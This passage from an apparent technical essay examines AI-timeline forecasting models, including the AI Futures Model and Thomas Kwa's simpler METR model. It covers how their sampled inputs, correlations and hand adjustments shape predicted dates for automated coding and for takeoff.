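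Engineers at Anthropic reported that its AI made them four times as productive, when its models had gained about 16 points since early 2025. That is a productivity gain of about 9% per point, so the condition fails. Cunningham and colleagues think even that figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the effect of each point to grow.

Changing one of these inputs alone can reverse the conclusion. If software efficiency has grown tenfold a year instead of threefold, λ/β is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. But faster software progress should also have made the index rise faster. With Cunningham and colleagues' values and training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, the index rises by about 17 points a year. With tenfold software progress, it rises by about 25.

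If the index rose by 17, each unit of software progress must have had less effect on capabilities than assumed. Lowering ε_{C,A} to match raises the threshold back to about 11%, and the condition fails again. Data on past AI progress therefore links the estimates of λ/β and ε_{C,A}, much as data on research links λ and β. A simulation that drew λ/β and ε_{C,A} independently would include many runs that contradict the data on past AI progress.

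## December 2025 to 2026: The AI Futures Model and a simpler alternative

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the two AI 2027 simulations with one, the AI Futures Model. Each run starts in the present and continues towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), so the same sampled inputs determine both when AI takes over coding and how fast AI progresses afterwards. A reader who expects coding automation in the 2030s can look at the takeoffs in just the runs where that happens, which was not possible with the AI 2027 forecasts.

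A run has three stages. The first ends with an *automated coder* (AC), which can replace an AI project's whole coding staff. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), whose *research taste* matches that of the best human researcher. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the third stage, AI does all the research on AI software and improves itself.

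The program uses the same formulas in every stage. At each step it does roughly the following:

1. It multiplies training compute by software efficiency, S, to get effective compute.
2. Effective compute determines the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The program combines human and AI coders across tasks much as Davidson's model does, but with a tighter bottleneck (ρ = −2 instead of −0.5). It then takes roughly the square root, to allow for diminishing returns to parallel work.
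3. It combines coding labour with the compute available for experiments to get experiment throughput, X.
4. Effective compute also determines the AI's research taste. AI replaces the researchers it surpasses, which raises the project's average taste, T.
5. Taste multiplied by throughput gives research effort, which improves software:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=S^{1-\beta}\,T\,X$$

The loop uses METR's time horizons only to determine how much effective compute an AC needs. The program converts METR's trend over time into a trend over effective compute and extends it to the horizon that the forecaster thinks an AC requires. Lifland's median for that horizon is about 125 years of work. The program then fits the schedule in step 2 so that AI can do all coding tasks at that level of effective compute.

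### Why early automation goes with fast takeoff

To measure how explosive a run is, the forecasters ask what would happen after full automation if only research taste improved. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. The growth rate of software is then proportional to S^(m − β), and each doubling of taste takes

$$b=2^{\,\beta/m-1}$$

times as long as the one before. This is the condition from the software-explosion models again, with m/β in place of r. Lifland's medians, β = 0.315 and m = 0.248, give b = 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last.

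The draws vary widely around that value. In 38% of Lifland's runs b is below 1, and in 17% it is below 0.7, roughly its value in the AI 2027 takeoff forecast. Among runs that reach a superhuman coder (SC) in 2027, 35% have b below 0.7, so a very explosive takeoff is about twice as likely in those runs as in the full set. If those runs are roughly the earliest tenth, a Gaussian copula with a correlation of about 0.3 between the SC date and b would produce that 35%.

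The forecasters give two reasons for the link. First, some shared inputs make automation more effective both before and after SC. A low β, for example, slows the rise in research difficulty throughout the run. Second, the forecasters correlated the inputs that govern how fast AI improves at coding with those that govern how fast its taste improves. They mentioned these correlations when they announced the model but did not give their size.

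Brendan Halstead, who works on the model with Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, later gave a reason to expect such a link. He thought early test results showing good research taste in a new AI system were also evidence that human-level coding was closer. This is a dependence between beliefs, and it would hold even if taste had no effect on coding.

A third link is the date when coding is automated. The forecasters expect compute growth to slow, so a project that automates coding later gets less new compute during takeoff. A reader noticed this effect when changing how much easier each successive time-horizon doubling gets lengthened takeoff from 2.7 years to more than four, even though that input is supposed to matter only before AC.

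Lifland tested the explanation by delaying AC to about the same date in two ways. With doublings that barely got easier, AC arrived in January 2040 and ASI in March 2044. With a longer initial doubling time, the dates were December 2039 and February 2044. Takeoff lasted four years and two months in both cases, which suggests that the AC date itself caused the effect. He added that a higher compute requirement for AC also makes the automation schedule less steep, which may account for part of the effect. Because b leaves out compute growth, the 17% and 35% figures don't include this third link.

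Kokotajlo is not sure that the overall relationship has the right sign. He reasons that if AC arrives late, a huge stock of chips will have accumulated by then, and the first methods to succeed will probably use compute wastefully. Takeoff could then be extremely fast, because there would be plenty of chips and plenty of waste to remove. The model includes the larger stock of chips, but it does not make easy software improvements more likely when AC arrives late. A forecaster who thinks they are more likely in that case would need to add a correlation in the opposite direction.

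Another reader thought the loop was missing a connection from experiments to research taste. People acquire taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and it goes out of date as the field moves on. In the model, AI's taste depends on effective compute, not on how many experiments the project runs. If the reader is right, a shortage of compute for experiments would slow research in two ways, by reducing throughput and by leaving AI with less experience to learn from.

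### Why dates moved by three to five years

With every input at its median, the older time-horizon model gives an SC date of January 2027 if growth accelerates and September 2028 if it is steady. The new model gives December 2031. Lifland divides the five-year difference from the accelerating version as follows:

| Change | Delay to SC |
|---|---|
| New input estimates, mostly for time horizons | about 1 year |
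| Less help from AI research automation before SC | about 2 years |
| Slower projected growth of compute and research staff | about 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | about 1 year |

The AI Futures Project attributes the change mainly to better modelling of AI research automation. This is the largest item, but it accounts for only two of the five years unless the compute needed for experiments is included in it.

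None of these figures measures the effect of correlated sampling, because they compare single runs at median inputs, which have no random draws to correlate. They also don't isolate the effect of changing the feedback, because the two-year item includes two repairs to the older model. Correcting the interpolation formula had moved that model's median by about nine months, and accounting for diminishing returns to research had moved it by about thirteen, so much of the two-year delay predates the new model.

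The changes probably also interact. Slower compute growth in the 2030s has little effect on a run that reaches SC in 2027, but a substantial effect once other changes have delayed SC to 2030. If so, the effect of each change depends on which changes Lifland makes first.

The size of the shift also varies between forecasters. In a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, one of Lifland's co-authors said his own shift was more like 2027 to 2029, because he and Lifland prefer different settings.

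The median of the runs can be roughly compared with the single run at median inputs. Lifland puts the new model's median SC date five years after the older model's. If the older median is the August 2027 date given in April, the new one is around August 2032, eight months later than the single run. "Five years" is rounded, so the gap between the new median and the single run could be two to fourteen months. One would expect such skewed inputs to produce a later median. For AC, Lifland's runs have a median in late 2030 and a 90th percentile in 2062.

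### One input that moves the date by 21 years

After studying the AI Futures Model closely, Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler one, partly because he distrusted the original's reliance on time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that one of the AI Futures Model's inputs sets how much easier or harder each time-horizon doubling gets. Changing that input alone can move the model's AC date from 2028 to 2049. The 2049 date corresponds to steady growth, in which doublings don't get easier.

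Kokotajlo made a similar change with his own settings, which moved AC from 2029 to 2034. The effect was smaller, probably in part because he requires a shorter time horizon than Lifland, which leaves fewer doublings for the shape of growth to affect.

Both tests hold the other inputs fixed, and Kokotajlo doubted that this was right. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which steady growth never reaches. He argued that anyone who insists on steady growth must therefore mean something else by a time horizon, and should reconsider what horizon an AC needs. If steady growth should go with a lower requirement, the 2049 result combines two inputs that don't belong together.

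The doubling time raises the same question. A forecaster can treat the faster doublings since 2024, about one every four months, as the start of acceleration or as a new steady rate. With the new steady rate, Kokotajlo's settings give an AC date of 2030, only a year later than his accelerating version. The date is late only if growth is steady and the recent speed-up is temporary. Kokotajlo leans towards thinking it is temporary, because companies have been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) from a very low base. So he can't dismiss the later dates, but their probability depends on how likely both conditions are to hold together, which can't be found by testing one input at a time.

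### Kwa's eight inputs

Kwa's model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It drops time horizons and research taste, and takes the growth of software efficiency as an input:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}C^{\zeta}\,S^{1-\beta}$$

L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of AI research and development that AI can do. Automated tasks never slow the research, so people work only on the remaining tasks, and labour per remaining task rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). The automated share follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute, CS, and approaches 100% without reaching it.

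| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of the exponents, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Sum of the exponents, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of further software progress, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
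| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more and more slowly |

Going from 50% to 73% automation requires multiplying effective compute by e^(1/v), which runs from 4.5 to 67 across the range of v. Kwa draws the inputs independently from triangular distributions, which peak inside each input's range and fall linearly to zero at both ends.

The note's summary gives late 2032 as the median date for 99% automation, while the body gives mid-2032. Kwa, who spent about 15 hours on the project, doesn't put much weight on the exact date.

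### How the exponents become dependent

The simulation needs values for α and ζ, but Kwa doesn't draw either. He draws labour's share of the exponents, s, and their sum, q, and then calculates

$$\alpha=s\,q,\qquad \zeta=(1-s)\,q$$

The two exponents therefore depend on each other even though the program makes only independent draws, as METR's note acknowledges. A higher share raises α and lowers ζ, while a higher sum raises both.

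We can estimate the size of the effect from the ranges if we assume that each distribution peaks at its midpoint. The share then has a mean of 0.235 and a standard deviation of 0.047, and the sum has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.041. Increasing the share by one standard deviation raises α by 0.042 and lowers ζ by the same amount. Increasing the sum by one standard deviation raises α by only 0.010 and ζ by 0.031. The share has the stronger influence, so the correlation between α and ζ is negative, at about −0.65.

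If Kwa had drawn α and ζ independently, with the same individual spreads, the standard deviation of their sum would have been 0.068 instead of 0.041, and about one run in seven would have had a sum outside his range. In some of those runs, the sum would have been above 1, which means that multiplying both labour and compute by ten would multiply research by more than ten.

The sum matters because labour and compute both grow quickly in this model. When they grow at the same rate, research input grows at that rate multiplied by α + ζ, regardless of the split between α and ζ. Kwa's choice of what to draw therefore cuts the uncertainty about the growth of research input by about 40%. It also helps explain why labour's share has little effect on his dates. The choice seems sensible because a forecaster may have a fair idea of the overall returns to research but very little idea of what labour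 contributes. Davidson and Houlden drew r instead of its components for the same reason.

### Links that independent draws leave out

Kwa also calculates the effective compute at which AI automates half the tasks, from today's automated share, f₀, and the slowness of automation. The growth in effective compute needed to reach 99% automation is

$$\ln\frac{E_{99}}{E_{2026}}=\frac1v\left[\ln 99+\ln\frac{1-f_0}{f_0}\right]$$

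Effective compute now grows 13-fold a year at the rates in the table. The last column below assumes this pace continues, so its figures illustrate the two inputs and are not Kwa's forecasts.

| Automated share in 2026 | 1/v | Growth needed | Years at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1,000-fold | 2.7 |
| 37.5% | 2.85 | 2 million-fold | 5.7 |
| 25% | 4.2 | 24 billion-fold | 9.3 |

Kwa draws these two inputs independently, but an argument he made when discussing the note links them closely. He supposed that AI could do at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025. The more it could do a year later, the faster automation must have progressed. With 13-fold growth in effective compute over the year, a share of 50% in January 2026 implies that 1/v is at most 1.9, and a share of 37.5% implies at most 2.9. A share of 25% allows values up to 8.9, far outside Kwa's range.

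A higher share today should therefore go with faster automation. Both make the date earlier, so including this correlation would make very early and very late dates more common. Kwa used the argument to cast doubt on the AI Futures Model's late dates but did not apply it to his own draws.

The late tail also depends on whether the inputs are correlated. According to METR's note, dates after 2036 require both slow automation and a high β. If "slow" means 1/v above 3.6, "high" means β above 0.9, and the distributions are again assumed to peak at their midpoints, independent draws produce this combination in about 0.4% of runs. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.7 produces it in about 2.5%. Nobody has measured that correlation, but Lifland and Jurkovic correlated the AI 2027 gaps because a forecaster may underestimate several difficulties at once, and that reason would apply here too.

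A member of the AI Futures team told Kwa that the model's probability of 99% automation before 2040 seemed implausibly high, and Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain. The independent draws only partly explain the high probability. The model also uses a single curve each for labour and compute, and a single number for the growth of software efficiency, although Kwa names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two key uncertainties about timelines.

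### How far the two models agree

Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. His median for 99% automation falls within about a year of the SC date that model gives with Lifland's median inputs. But he based his own inputs largely on other timeline models and on asking around, and his path for compute after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model. The agreement is therefore evidence that the extra detail doesn't change the date much, but weaker evidence that the date is right.

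The feedback is also much weaker in Kwa's model. At the midpoints of his ranges, going from 37.5% to 99% automation raises labour per remaining task about 62-fold, but α is so small that research becomes only 2.4 times as fast. The forecast date depends more on the assumed growth of compute than on AI speeding up its own development, so it is less sensitive to errors in the feedback and more sensitive to errors in projected compute.

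The two models also treat coding and research taste differently. The AI Futures Model gives each skill its own inputs and correlates them. In METR's note, Kwa treats early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding involves, so a single automated share covers both. This in effect assumes that the two skills always advance together. He ignores taste beyond the human level, which drives the fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Model, so he presents his model as a forecast of timelines only.

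### Three ways to date the automated coder

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead revised the AI Futures Model in summer 2026. They too had become dissatisfied with time horizons, and added two other ways to set the effective compute that an AC needs. One extends the trend in *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The other extends the relationship between AI capabilities and the leading company's revenue, using an estimate of the revenue a company would have when it first builds an AC.

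Each forecaster weights the three methods, with the most weight on coding uplift. The program runs each method separately and combines the results as a weighted mixture, so each run uses only one method and never averages requirements across methods.

This affects the width of the forecast. Suppose the three methods have the same median date and each has a standard deviation of 3 years. The mixture also has a standard deviation of 3 years, regardless of how correlated the methods' estimates are. If each run instead averaged three independent estimates, the standard deviation would fall to 1.7 years. If the estimates had a correlation of 0.7, it would fall only to 2.7 years.

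The three methods are not independent, although Kokotajlo was struck that they gave "basically the same answer, independently" and made his own forecast slightly more confident than the mixture. They differ in how they set the requirement for AC, but they share the rest of the model, including the growth of compute and staff and the returns to research. All three also use the same estimate of today's coding uplift to fit the automation schedule, and each forecaster chose the inputs for all three. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they acknowledge that they may have been biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the output of a simplified uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

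That simplified model has only three inputs, so their dependence is easy to see. It assumes that uplift minus 1, the *extra* speed from AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians for these inputs are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at AC. With these values, the extra speed must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

The evidence for today's uplift and for the doubling time comes partly from the same surveys. Anthropic employees reported an uplift of 1.25 and, seven months later, 4, so the extra speed rose from 0.25 to 3, or about three and a half doublings. That implies a doubling time of about 2 months, which the forecasters lengthen to 3.5 because the latest AI system was ahead of the long-term trend. Kokotajlo argues that employees probably exaggerate the uplift, but that the doubling time is about right unless the exaggeration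 has been growing.

This holds if employees overstate the extra speed by a constant factor. If they instead overstate their total productivity by a fifth each time, the true figures would be 1.04 and 3.3, and the extra speed would have doubled almost six times. The same mistake would then make today's uplift look too high and its growth too slow. A forecaster who draws the two inputs independently would miss that these errors partly cancel.

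### Other changes in 2026

One fix to the program corrected how it handled the feedback from AI speeding up AI research. To convert METR's trend over time into a trend over effective compute, the program had assumed that recent progress was as fast as it would have been without AI help. As AI began to speed up research noticeably, this assumption made the program underestimate how much effective compute each gain in time horizon had required. The forecast then added AI help from the present onwards, so its predicted date for AC was too early.

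For example, suppose effective compute has been growing 20-fold a year, but would have grown only 15-fold without AI. The faulty conversion would understate the growth needed for AC by about 10% on a log scale. The error is a form of double counting, because the recent trend already includes some of AI's help that the simulation adds later.

The forecasters also added a delay to the loop. A company has to train a new AI system before it can benefit from better training methods, and the earlier version ignored this training time. Including the delay made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

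After seeing results from a forthcoming test of research taste, Lifland also raised his medians for how quickly AI's taste improves, from 2.1 to 2.3, and for the value of a top researcher's taste relative to a typical researcher's, from 3.7 to 4. In the model, m is proportional to the first input multiplied by the logarithm of the second, so the two changes raise m by about 16%. If the December values of m and β otherwise still apply, b falls from 1.2 to about 1.07. One test moved both inputs in the same direction, and future tests might do the same, which is a reason to correlate them.

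### Adjusting the results by hand

The forecasters adjust the model's output to reach their final views, and these adjustments may not preserve the link between dates and takeoff. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for AC from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. He also raised the chance that ASI follows AC within three years from 43% to 60%, because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy. These are separate distributions, so they don't specify how takeoff depends on the date of AC in his final view.

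Halstead used a different method in 2026. He got a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 from the model and lowered it to 60%. He then reweighted the runs to match his revised dates, so each run kept its own takeoff.

Suppose that takeoff lasts less than a year in 40% of the runs with AC before 2030 and in 15% of the rest. The chance of such a takeoff is then 32.5% with the model's dates and 30% with Halstead's. His more cautious dates automatically make fast takeoff slightly less likely. If he had adjusted only the distribution of dates, the chance of fast takeoff would have stayed the same.

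Halstead also drew a maximum takeoff length for each run, with equal probabilities of two years, five years, ten years and no limit, to allow for faster chip production. Each run also had a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for research steps that nobody can speed up. He drew the maximum independently of the date of AC, but Kokotajlo's argument about accumulated chips would be a reason to make the shorter limits more likely in runs where AC arrives later.
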